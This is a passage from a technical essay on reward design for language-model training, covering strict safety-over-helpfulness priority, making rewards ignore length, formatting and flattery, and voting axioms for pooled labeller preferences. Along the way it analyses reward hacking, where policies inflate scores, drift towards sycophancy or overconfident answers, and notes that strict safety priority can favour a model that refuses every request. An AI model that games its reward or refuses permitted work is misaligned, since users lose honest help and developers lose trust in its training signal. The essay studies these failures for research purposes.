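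1. Every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe answer.
2. More helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, since detailed instructions for a crime are worse than vague ones.
3. At some fixed safety level C₁, differences in R equal differences in H. At some fixed helpfulness level C₂, differences in R equal differences in S.

Their theorem also assumes that R is twice differentiable and that its slope in H is a continuous function of S alone, written F(S). The assumption about the slope is substantial, because it rules out diminishing returns to helpfulness. It implies that

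$$R(H,S) = F(S)\,H + G(S)$$

for some function G. Requirement 3 then gives F(C₁) = 1 at the fixed safety level, and C₂F(S) + G(S) = S + c at the fixed helpfulness level, where c is a constant. Substituting for G,

$$R(H,S) = F(S)\,(H - C_2) + S + c$$

By requirement 2, F(S) must have the same sign as S. Zhang and colleagues make the simplest choice, F(S) = S, with C₁ = 1, C₂ = −1 and c = 0:

$$R = S(H+1) + S = S\cdot H + 2S$$

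The derivation hasn't used requirement 1, so it needs a separate check. The reward equals S(H + 2), and H + 2 lies between 1 and 3, so R always has the same sign as S. Every safe answer therefore beats every unsafe one. This would fail with C₂ = 1, because the reward would be S·H, and a safe but useless answer (S = 1, H = −1) would score −1 while a harmful and useless one would score 1. The coefficient doesn't have to be 2. With F(S) = S, any value above 1 and up to 2 meets all three requirements.

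The priority applies only between safe and unsafe answers. Among safe answers, the two scores trade off as usual. For example, an answer with S = 0.5 and H = 1 scores 1.5, while a safer one with S = 0.7 and H = 0 scores 1.4. Near the boundary, safe and unsafe answers can earn almost the same reward. With H = 0, a safety score of 0.01 earns 0.02 and a score of −0.01 earns −0.02, so a tiny rating error can reverse their order.

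In practice, the model rates its own answers as either safe or unsafe and scores their helpfulness from 1 to 5. If the two safety ratings become 1 and −1, safe answers get a reward of H + 2 and unsafe ones get −(H + 2), so the rewards differ by at least 2. This removes the problem near the line, but training then uses only two points of a function that the theorem derives for a continuous range.

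Three rounds of training on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, raised its StrongReject score from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on general instructions also rose from 26% to 39%. The main ablations vary the training data and procedure but not the reward formula, so they don't show how much the formula contributed.

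### The order fails for gambles

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer (S = 1, H = 1) 90% of the time and a harmful one (S = −1, H = −1) 10% of the time. Its average reward under the STAIR formula is

$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 2.6$$

A policy that always gives a safe, moderately helpful answer (S = 0.5, H = 0) earns 1.0. If that answer were perfectly safe, it would earn 2, but the policy that does harm one time in ten would still earn more.

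During training, STAIR explores many continuations of a line of reasoning and scores each step by the average reward of the answers that follow. A step that usually leads to excellent answers but sometimes to harmful ones can therefore outscore a step that always leads to safe, mediocre ones.

A larger weight on safety reduces the problem without removing it. If helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1 and a harmful response loses 100 points, no single harmful response can score higher than a harmless one. But a 1-in-1,000 risk of harm lowers the average score by only 0.1, so a policy scores higher on average by accepting the risk if this raises its average helpfulness by more than 0.1. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the same gain in helpfulness still outweighs a 1-in-100,000 risk.

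This matters because real training can't set the probability of each response separately. It adjusts shared parameters, and each adjustment changes the probabilities of many responses at once. Agents also take actions whose effects they can't foresee. The available choices are gambles in both cases. If training could set each probability separately, it would keep the excellent answers and drop the harmful ones. In the ideal RLHF policy with β = 1, for example, a penalty of 100 multiplies the odds of a harmful response by e^(−100), which is practically zero.

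### Gates, thresholds and slack

Yu and colleagues' rubric gate gives zero reward to any response that fails an essential criterion. This sets a minimum but not a complete priority order, because the weighted sum still applies to every response that passes. Because all failing responses receive zero, the policy gets no reward for failing less badly.

Rescaling the scores can change which responses pass the gate. Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within the group of responses to the same prompt, which spreads out scores that lie close together. If no score in the group exceeds a threshold, the printed formula stretches the scores over the range from 0 to 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and four responses score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the only essential criterion. The best of them moves up to 0.5, which the gate accepts as a partial pass, so a failing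 response keeps its reward. When some scores do exceed the threshold, a passing response can fail. For example, if the scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the middle one drops to 0.33. Neither can happen when every score is 0 or 1, but the system also uses graded scores, such as the similarity between two texts.

Another approach is to relax the priority. With a threshold, extra safety stops counting once an option is safe enough, and the options that meet the threshold are ranked by helpfulness. With slack, any option within a set distance of the safest one remains eligible. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 planning algorithm that converges if each objective has some slack.

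Allowing slack in the higher-priority objective can make choices inconsistent. Suppose policies A, B and C are safe 99.9%, 99.2% and 98.5% of the time, each is more helpful than the one before, and the slack is one percentage point. B beats A and C beats B, because each pair is within the slack and the more helpful policy wins. But A beats C, because their gap of 1.4 points exceeds the slack. Comparing every option with the safest one avoids this cycle, but makes the choice between B and C depend on whether A is available. With all three policies available, the designer picks B. Without A, B is the safest policy, C falls within the slack, and the designer picks C.

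### A priority rule that works backwards

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a small language model trained to write research proposals. Another model judges whether each proposal meets nine criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks and a sound method. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. If a proposal meets P primary and Q secondary criteria, the reward that the paper calls lexicographic is

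$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + Q & \text{if } P \le 3 \end{cases}$$

A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, but one that meets all nine criteria earns 5. If the first proposal met a fourth primary criterion, its reward would drop from 7 to 4. The rule therefore violates monotonicity as well as priority.

The accompanying explanation describes the same rule as the formula, so the error is not just a misprint. Secondary criteria are supposed to provide extra guidance early on and drop out once the primary ones are nearly met, so that they don't dilute the signal. But dropping them lowers the total. A reward of 5P + Q would have given the intended order, because Q is at most 4 and cannot make up for a missing primary criterion.

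The mistake probably affected only a minority of proposals. In the final test, the trained model's first drafts met an average of 1.45 of the five primary criteria, and its revised proposals met 3.17. When a proposal meets fewer than four of the five, the reward is a plain count of all nine criteria. *EvoIdeator* attributes the model's weaker results on innovation and length to the priority on scientific rigour, but this explanation is doubtful because the reward gave every criterion the same weight for most proposals.

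### Ordered preference data

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds the priority into the training data. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and helpfulness, and uses the scores to write an improved response. In each pair of responses, the more harmless one is preferred, or the more helpful one if they are equally harmless. The model then learns directly from these pairs, without a separate reward model.

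With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised the harmlessness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 9.62 to 9.90 on one set of prompts and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. When Huang and colleagues instead ranked responses by a weighted sum that favoured harmlessness 9:1, the model also scored 9.90 for harmlessness but only 6.17 for helpfulness.

Strict priority and the 9:1 weighted sum rank responses almost identically. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so two responses can differ by at most nine points in helpfulness, which is worth one point of harmlessness at that ratio. The weighted sum therefore orders every pair as strict priority does, except that it ties two responses when one is a point more harmless and the other is nine points more helpful. The strict-priority version's extra helpfulness must come from something else, most likely the improved responses or the filtering of unreliable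 scores. Huang and colleagues mention neither in their description of the weighted-sum version.

The training loss also works against the priority. It gives more weight to pairs whose total scores differ more, and the total is the unweighted sum of harmlessness and helpfulness. Suppose the winner scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and the loser scores 5 and 7. Both total 12, so the pair gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it, even though a priority rule is meant to settle this kind of conflict.

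An appendix proves that a weighted sum gives harmlessness strict priority over helpfulness if the weight on harmlessness exceeds 2M/g, where M is the largest possible helpfulness score and g is the smallest gap between two different harmlessness scores. If scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, any weight above 20 is enough. However, the result covers only single responses, and the appendix then analyses a different loss from the one used in training.

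On prompts from WildGuard, a dataset not used in training, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

### Choosing a teacher by priority

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, use the priority order to choose which teacher model corrects a student model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each word in it. Jang and colleagues trained several teachers, each specialised in one or more objectives. Their method checks each answer against the objectives in order and uses the teacher for the first objective the answer fails to meet. A wrong answer goes to the correctness teacher, even if it is also too long. If an answer meets every objective, the method makes no correction.

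A teacher of conciseness might still push the student towards skipping steps it needs. The method therefore compares each correction with those that higher-priority teachers would make, and removes any part that opposes them. If d is the chosen teacher's correction and c is that of a higher-priority teacher, the new correction is

$$d - \frac{\min(d\cdot c,\,0)}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,c$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For example, suppose d = (2, −1) and c = (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict, and the formula changes d to (2, 0). If the dot product is positive, d stays the same.

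Jang and colleagues tested the method on contest mathematics with a model of about 30 billion parameters. They measured how much of the best specialist's improvement over the starting model the student kept. A value of 100% means it matched the specialist, and a negative value means it got worse than the starting model. With four teachers and five objectives, in order of priority from left to right, the results were:

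| Method | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |
| Priority order, conflicts left in | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| Random choice of teacher | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| Reward with correctness gate | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Weighted sum, 25:1:1 | −25.7% | 5.6% | −35.6% | 36.0% | 46.3% |

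Even when the weighted sum counted correctness 25 times as heavily as either reasoning quality or conciseness, accuracy fell slightly below the starting model's. With equal weights, the average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens (pieces of words) to 6,200, and accuracy dropped from 71.1% to 55.9%.

The percentages in the table make some differences look larger than they are. The best specialist was only about four percentage points more accurate than the starting model, so the priority order beat the correctness gate by about 1.4 points of accuracy. The four-teacher result also comes from a single training run.

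The priority order did not improve verification or efficiency. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict ordering can leave later objectives with too little training signal. If half of all answers passed each check, only one in sixteen would reach the fifth. They also describe the method as a local heuristic that does not guarantee the trained policy will follow the order.

### When strict priority is worth its cost

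Strict priority has a practical advantage over any weighted sum because errors in the lower-priority score can't override the higher-priority one. In a weighted sum, a policy that learns to inflate its helpfulness score can eventually outweigh a fixed penalty for harm if the score has no upper limit, but a lexicographic order prevents this. The designer also doesn't have to decide how much helpfulness would justify a given harm, which is hard to do and harder to defend in public.

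But strict priority ignores every lower objective unless policies tie on the top one, and exact ties are rare when scores are continuous. Suppose two policies have estimated rates of harm of 0.0100% and 0.0101%. Strict priority selects the first, even if it is useless and the difference is only noise. In the dosing example, if a wrong dose counts as unsafe and a referral as safe, the system could justify answering only if it were 100% accurate. A system that refuses every request may be the only one that satisfies such a rule. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where trade-offs are unacceptable, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

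Refusing can also cause harm. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm and may feel dismissed by a generic refusal. If the safety score counts only harmful content, giving safety strict priority favours the refusal. If the score also counts harm from failing to help, the refusal may rank lower, but then almost every response carries some risk and ties on safety become even rarer.

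Strict priority works best when many useful options completely satisfy the top objective. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that it must not leave. Most useful actions involve no attempt to leave, so they tie on the first objective and the system can choose the most helpful one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies lexicographic utilities to corrigibility, a system's acceptance of correction and shutdown. A graded measure of how harmful a response is works less well as the top objective, unless the designer first reduces it to a few levels. Choosing where to divide the levels again requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

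Developers also state priorities in words alone. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used it in training. A ranking in words clearly rules out an action that is certain to undermine human control, but it doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-billion chance is enough. Safety First would rule out an action with that chance, while a reward with a large but finite weight would allow it if the task were valuable enough.

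## Making a reward ignore what should not matter

Monotonicity and lexicographic priority apply to qualities that should affect the reward, but a response also has features that should not. Padding a correct answer, opening it with praise for the user or splitting it into more paragraphs doesn't improve it, but reward models often score such versions higher. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five of these style biases, including preferences for long responses and many paragraph breaks.

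*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which an irrelevant feature gains influence over a learned reward. Winning responses may have more of the feature than losing ones, so that it predicts the label directly. Or the feature may accompany a real quality, as length accompanies completeness, so that training attributes some of that quality's effect to the feature. Both effects depend on where the comparisons come from, so a larger sample from the same source reproduces them more precisely instead of removing them.

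Counterfactual invariance is the axiom that rules out such influence. For a reward *r* and an irrelevant feature with possible values z and z′, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, state it as

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

Here T is a prompt with its response, and T(z) is what that pair would have been if the feature had taken the value z. If length is irrelevant, the same answer must earn the same reward in 50 words and in 100. If flattery is irrelevant, deleting "You're right, great question" must not change the reward. If formatting is irrelevant, neither must turning a bulleted list into a sentence. The equation has to hold for each response separately, which is much harder than making it hold on average.

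### Averaging over every version

A reward can be made invariant by construction when the irrelevant changes form a finite group. This means that the set of changes is finite and includes doing nothing, that making any two changes in a row is equivalent to making one in the set, and that each change can be undone by one in the set.

Suppose a user asks for two painkillers sold without a prescription, and the response lists ibuprofen and paracetamol. The order shouldn't matter. The group has two members, leaving the list alone and swapping the items. If a trained reward model gives 1.4 to one order and 1.0 to the other, the developer can replace both scores with their average, 1.2. In general, for a group G,

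$$\bar r(y) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} r(g\cdot y)$$

This works because applying some change h to the response first only reorders the terms of the sum. The new sum contains r(g·h·y) for every g, and as g runs through the group, so does g·h. This holds for any r, regardless of how it was trained.

Averaging removes the reward's dependence on order and nothing else. That is harmless for painkillers but not for the steps of a recipe. If both orders count equally, then of all rewards that ignore order, the average is the closest to the original in squared error.

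Computation is a bigger obstacle, since a list of five items has 120 orders and a list of ten has about 3.6 million. Sorting the items alphabetically before scoring takes less computation. Every order then becomes the same text and gets the same reward, though this reward depends on how the model happens to score alphabetical lists. The same method works for some formatting. If a program removes bold type before scoring, two responses that differ only in bold type get the same reward.

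### Why length and tone don't fit

Shortening an answer usually can't be undone, because the short version doesn't determine the long one. There are many ways to cut 100 words to 50, and most of them leave something out. Wang and colleagues consider it very hard to produce the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response. Changing only the tone is similarly difficult. Taking the hedges out of a medical answer makes it sound more confident but also changes its claims.

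Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, point out that length and content vary together in natural text, so an edit to one usually shifts the other. They try to change length alone by adding filler, repeating sentences or cutting redundancy, then use a classifier to check that the meaning is unchanged. They train on the edited pair with the preference reversed if these edits reverse the reward model's preference in more than half of the trials for that pair. The method is limited by how well the classifier recognises equal meaning.

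*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that in almost every causal model with discrete variables, a function that is invariant to an irrelevant feature can depend only on things that feature doesn't influence. Swapping two list items is one of the rare exceptions, because the change is exact and reversible. But if length influences every part of a response, the only invariant rewards are those that give all responses the same score, so developers may have to settle for approximate invariance to length.

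### Penalising statistical dependence

Wang and colleagues replace the axiom with one of its consequences. In their causal model, an invariant reward is statistically independent of the irrelevant feature. If that feature is length, for example, long and short responses have the same distribution of rewards. This independence can be measured without counterfactual responses.

They sort the training responses into bins by the feature, such as length, and compare the rewards in every pair of bins. The training loss becomes

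$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l, with σ the logistic function. P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes a large family of smooth functions, averages each function within each of the two bins, and returns the largest squared difference between the two averages, so it detects differences in spread as well as in the mean. A conditional version of the method applies the penalty to preferred and rejected responses separately.

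To test the penalty on flattery, they built a dataset of 1,727 examples in which a user proposes an answer and expresses doubt. The phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B against each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of the prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.64%, and its conditional version reduced it to 19.78%. The user's proposed answer was always correct, so the experiment measured the removal of a stock phrase, not whether the model would contradict a user who was wrong.

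Results on reviews were mixed. Wang and colleagues filtered three datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular topic, such as food, and then trained systems to classify reviews as positive or negative. On Yelp reviews that mentioned price, the conditional penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 99.0%. On IMDB film reviews, it cut the measured bias by about two-thirds, but average accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 73.9% to 57.6%, not far above chance. The unconditional penalty removed less of the bias on IMDB but raised accuracy to 88.0%.

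They also applied the penalty to 35,567 conversations that mentioned demographic groups, sorted into 60 bins. A measure of how much age, race and gender influenced the trained system's decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional version of the penalty and to 0.058 with the unconditional one.

### Independence is not invariance

A reward can be independent of a feature across a dataset and still react to it in every single response. Suppose a reward model scores answers as follows:

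| | With bullet points | Without bullet points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 1 | 0 |
| Legal answers | 0 | 1 |

If the two kinds of answer are equally common and use bullet points equally often, half of the answers with bullet points earn 1 and half earn 0, and the same is true of answers without them. The two reward distributions match, so the penalty is zero, even though adding bullet points to an answer always changes its reward.

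Fawkes and Evans use an example with this structure to prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often the outcome stays the same when the feature changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for an invariant reward, and hope that it steers training towards one.

Real reward models show a similar problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. On a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school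 mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers.

A reward can also be invariant and still incur the unconditional penalty. In the flattery data, a reward that gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one, whatever the opening phrase, is invariant. But 80% of the answers with the phrase are preferred, so their rewards average 0.8, while those without it average 0.2, and the unconditional penalty applies to this difference. Subtracting 0.6 whenever the phrase appears would equalise the averages but destroy the invariance. The conditional version avoids the problem here because preferred answers all earn 1 with or without the phrase.

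Fawkes and Evans give the general rule that invariance implies independence only when one holds a suitable set of other variables fixed, roughly those that affect both the feature and the reward. When the feature is length, that set would probably have to include how much detail each question needed, which preference datasets don't record.

### Splitting the representation

A dependence penalty requires a list of irrelevant features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method that does not need one. A reward model normally turns the text into numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from them. CausalRM splits the embedding into two codes, one for causes of quality and one for everything else, and computes the reward from only the first.

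Four pressures shape the codes during training:

- The rewards computed from the first code must predict the human comparisons.
- A penalty limits how much information the first code carries.
- A decoder must be able to rebuild the original embedding from both codes together, so that neither becomes empty.
- A second predictor, the adversary, learns to guess the comparisons from the second code, while the encoder learns to make it fail.

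Yang and colleagues trained one version on solutions to mathematics problems and another on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, both using 7-billion-parameter models. On new comparisons from the same sources, both versions were more accurate than a standard reward model, with 70.1% versus 67.9% for mathematics and 72.3% versus 70.6% for dialogue. A system trained with the mathematics reward solved 74.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for the standard reward and 72.5% for the best competing method.

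They also tested invariance to irrelevant features. When they grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length, the groups' average rewards had a standard deviation of only 0.03. In dialogue, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected training responses, and to 30% of both kinds in the test. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for the standard reward model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

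The reward ignores the second code by construction, but nothing guarantees that length or a stock phrase ends up there. If a phrase predicts the winners in the training data, the first pressure favours putting it in the first code, and the adversary penalises leaving it in the second, so the good result must have another source. A competing method that limits information without splitting the embedding lost 4.0 points in the same test, so the limit probably accounts for most of the improvement. The length result is an average over groups of responses, so it can hide opposite effects within a group, as in the bullet-point example.

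### Teaching indifference with ties

Developers can also add pairs of responses that ought to get the same reward and label them as ties. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest when Δ = 0, where it equals 0.69. A difference of 2 in either direction raises it to 1.13.

True ties are hard to find, since paraphrasing an answer may change its content. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) get around this with a method called Crome, which takes two answers to one question and pairs both with an unrelated question. For example, a long, well-formatted explanation of photosynthesis and a short, plain one are equally useless as answers to a question about income tax. If the reward model still prefers one of them, the reason is presumably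 length or formatting. Crome doesn't need a list of irrelevant features either.

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy all the ties, so Srivastava and colleagues add pairs that differ in quality. A language model names the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The reward model must give the better version a higher score.

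Crome was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. With a 9-billion-parameter model and the Bradley–Terry loss, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%, and on the benchmark's safety questions from 69.3% to 84.1%. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 83.5% overall and scored higher than Crome on the hardest chat questions (69.2% versus 65.8%).

A second benchmark, reWordBench, applies 23 changes to RewardBench that preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. A version of Crome that compares two responses directly, instead of scoring each one, beat the earlier method on 21 of them. But its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on the original RewardBench, compared with a 21.5% drop for the earlier method.

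With ties under unrelated questions, a reward model could also learn to give equal scores only when the answers miss the question, and still reward length when they don't. Srivastava and colleagues tried a second kind of tie, in which they kept the question and rewrote the losing answer until its content matched the winner's. This version did best on reWordBench, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

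Some ties affect training more than others. Moya and colleagues analyse models in which the score is a weighted sum of features. A tie changes the weights in proportion to tanh(Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. This factor is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 at a difference of 1 and 0.96 at a difference of 4. They prove that picking the ties with the largest score differences gives the greatest expected benefit among methods that use only those differences. The proof assumes that changes to the training data are small, and that the irrelevant differences within ties are normally distributed and follow the same pattern as in the training data. In their experiments, this selection reduced reliance on irrelevant features about as much as random selection did, with fewer ties.

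A badly chosen tie can make a reward depend more on features it should ignore. Suppose a reward adds 2 for each unit of length and subtracts 1 for each unit of formatting, and one of two tied responses has one more unit of each. Their rewards then differ by 1. Training shrinks this difference by lowering both weights, say to 1.9 and −1.1, so the model relies less on length and more on formatting. If responses typically differ twice as much in formatting as in length, and the two differences are uncorrelated, the average squared influence of the two features rises from 8 to 8.45, measured relative to that of length alone with a weight of 1.

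### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Making a reward ignore one feature doesn't stop the policy from exploiting another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B against a published reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they raised the penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

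A length penalty makes the reward fall as length rises, so it isn't an invariance, and a milder correction might have done less damage. But even a reward that ignored length completely could still favour a confident tone. Irrelevant features are also linked to one another, so correcting for one could shift another. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a preference for brevity could favour flattery, although flattery did not change significantly in their training experiment. They also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none had measured enough other features in the trained policy to rule out such a shift.

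### Features that matter for some prompts

The main objection to all these methods is that few features are irrelevant in every context. Formatting matters when a user asks for a table, and praise is appropriate in a birthday toast. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that users sometimes ask for longer answers, and questions whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero.

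Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the prompt determine how much length counts. Their reward is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

The quality score q and the length score ℓ come from separate outputs of one network. Training pushes q's correlation with length towards zero and ℓ's as high as possible. The weight w on ℓ depends only on the prompt. Suppose a detailed answer has q = 1 and ℓ = 2, and a brief one has q = 1.5 and ℓ = 0. The detailed answer scores higher when w = 0.5 (2 to 1.5), but the brief one scores higher when w = 0 (1.5 to 1).

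They compared this reward with two methods that suppress length for every prompt, using human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Data balanced by length | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length score discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

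Both uniform methods reduced overall accuracy. Each cut errors on length-neutral pairs by about as many percentage points as it added on length-sensitive pairs, but the figures imply that nearly 60% of the pairs were length-sensitive. A policy trained with the prompt-dependent reward beat one trained with the standard reward in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, and its answers were about 13% shorter on average. When the reward discarded the length score, the policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%.

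The gain in accuracy is only one percentage point. Bu and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the lengths of the winner and loser, so the last two columns don't show which prompts needed a long answer.

When the changes form a group, a reward can be made exactly invariant to them on some prompts and not others. For example, a developer could average the reward over all orderings of the list items when the prompt asks for an unordered list, and leave the reward alone when it asks for a recipe. The invariance is exact wherever the averaging applies, because the choice to average is the same for every response to a prompt. Someone still has to decide which prompts should get the averaging, and a wrong decision either erases a real difference between responses or leaves the bias in place.

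Bu and colleagues learn that decision from the same comparisons that led the standard model to overvalue length. If labellers favour padded answers to a certain kind of question, the fitted weight w will be high for those questions, just as it would be if users wanted the detail.

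## Why standard training violates unanimity and majority rule

When labellers disagree, fitting one reward function to all their comparisons determines whose preferences prevail. Ge and colleagues argue that the voting axioms of social choice theory suit AI training better than the usual statistical justification for the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that disagreement is noise around one correct answer. But people who disagree about how an AI system should behave may have different values.

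The issue predates chatbots. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) describes a project in which online workers compared pairs of kidney patients and chose who should get a transplant. The researchers pooled the answers, fitted one Bradley–Terry model and used its ranking to help an algorithm prioritise patients. If every worker had ranked one patient above another, the model should presumably have ranked them the same way. Ge and colleagues prove that the standard way of fitting a reward can violate even this requirement.

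### Responses as points, voters as directions

In their linear social choice model, the reward is θ·x, a weighted sum of a response's known features *x*. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation and training only a final layer on top of it. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the representation too, so the linear model is a simplification.

Each voter also has a list of weights, *v*, and prefers whichever response has the higher v·x. Doubling *v* doesn't change any preference, so only its direction matters. A voter prefers A to B when v·(x_A − x_B) is positive, so the preference depends on the difference between the two responses' features.

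A voter can be a person or a written principle. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters that each compare responses by a single standard. Unanimity is much more common among a few principles than among many labellers. Two unrelated principles would agree on half of all pairs, while 40 unrelated labellers would almost never all agree.

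### The two axioms

Let w(A ≻ B) be the share of voters who prefer A to B.

- *Pareto optimality*: if w(A ≻ B) = 1, then r(A) > r(B).
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: suppose some ranking puts A above B exactly when w(A ≻ B) > 1/2, for every pair of responses. If the model can produce that ranking, the reward must produce it.

In ordinary elections, every standard voting method satisfies Pareto optimality, but only some satisfy pairwise majority consistency.

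A majority ranking doesn't always exist. Suppose a third of voters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and the axiom doesn't apply when one occurs.

The majority ranking can also be one that no linear reward produces, in which case failing to match it doesn't violate the axiom. Ge and colleagues give an example with three features and three voters, each of whom cares almost entirely about a different feature. Three specialised responses score 1 on one feature and 0 on the others, three mirror images score −1 in place of 1, and a compromise scores 1/4 on all three features. Every voter ranks the matching specialist first and the compromise second, so the compromise beats each specialist by two votes to one. But the compromise's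 reward is a quarter of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest absolute weight, so a specialist or a mirror image always scores higher.

### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge and colleagues consider any training method that minimises a total of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{A \ne B} n_{A \succ B}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(B) - r_\theta(A)\big)$$

Here n is the number of voters who prefer A to B, and ℓ is the penalty for a given gap in the wrong direction. Setting ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^z) gives Bradley–Terry fitting. They prove that minimising this loss can violate both axioms whenever two conditions hold:

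1. Some value of z has ℓ(z) < ℓ(0).
2. ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

This covers both the Bradley–Terry loss and the hinge loss that OpenAI's researchers used to fit the weights on their safety rules. Condition 1 excludes losses such as max(0, z), which can be minimised by giving everything a reward of zero.

Their counterexample starts with three responses and three voters, two of whom share the direction (1, 1):

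| Response | Features | Score for two voters, (1, 1) | Score for one voter, (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Two voters rank the responses a, b, c and the third ranks them c, b, a. At the Bradley–Terry optimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Response a wins two-thirds of its comparisons with b and two-thirds of those with c, and b wins one-third against a and two-thirds against c. Since c always has a reward of 0, this gives

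$$\sigma(r_a - r_b) + \sigma(r_a) = \tfrac43, \qquad \sigma(r_b - r_a) + \sigma(r_b) = 1$$

where σ is the logistic function. The second equation holds only if r_a = 2r_b. The first then becomes σ(r_b) + σ(2r_b) = 4/3, so r_b is about 0.47 and r_a about 0.94. The weights that produce these rewards are θ ≈ (0.47, 0).

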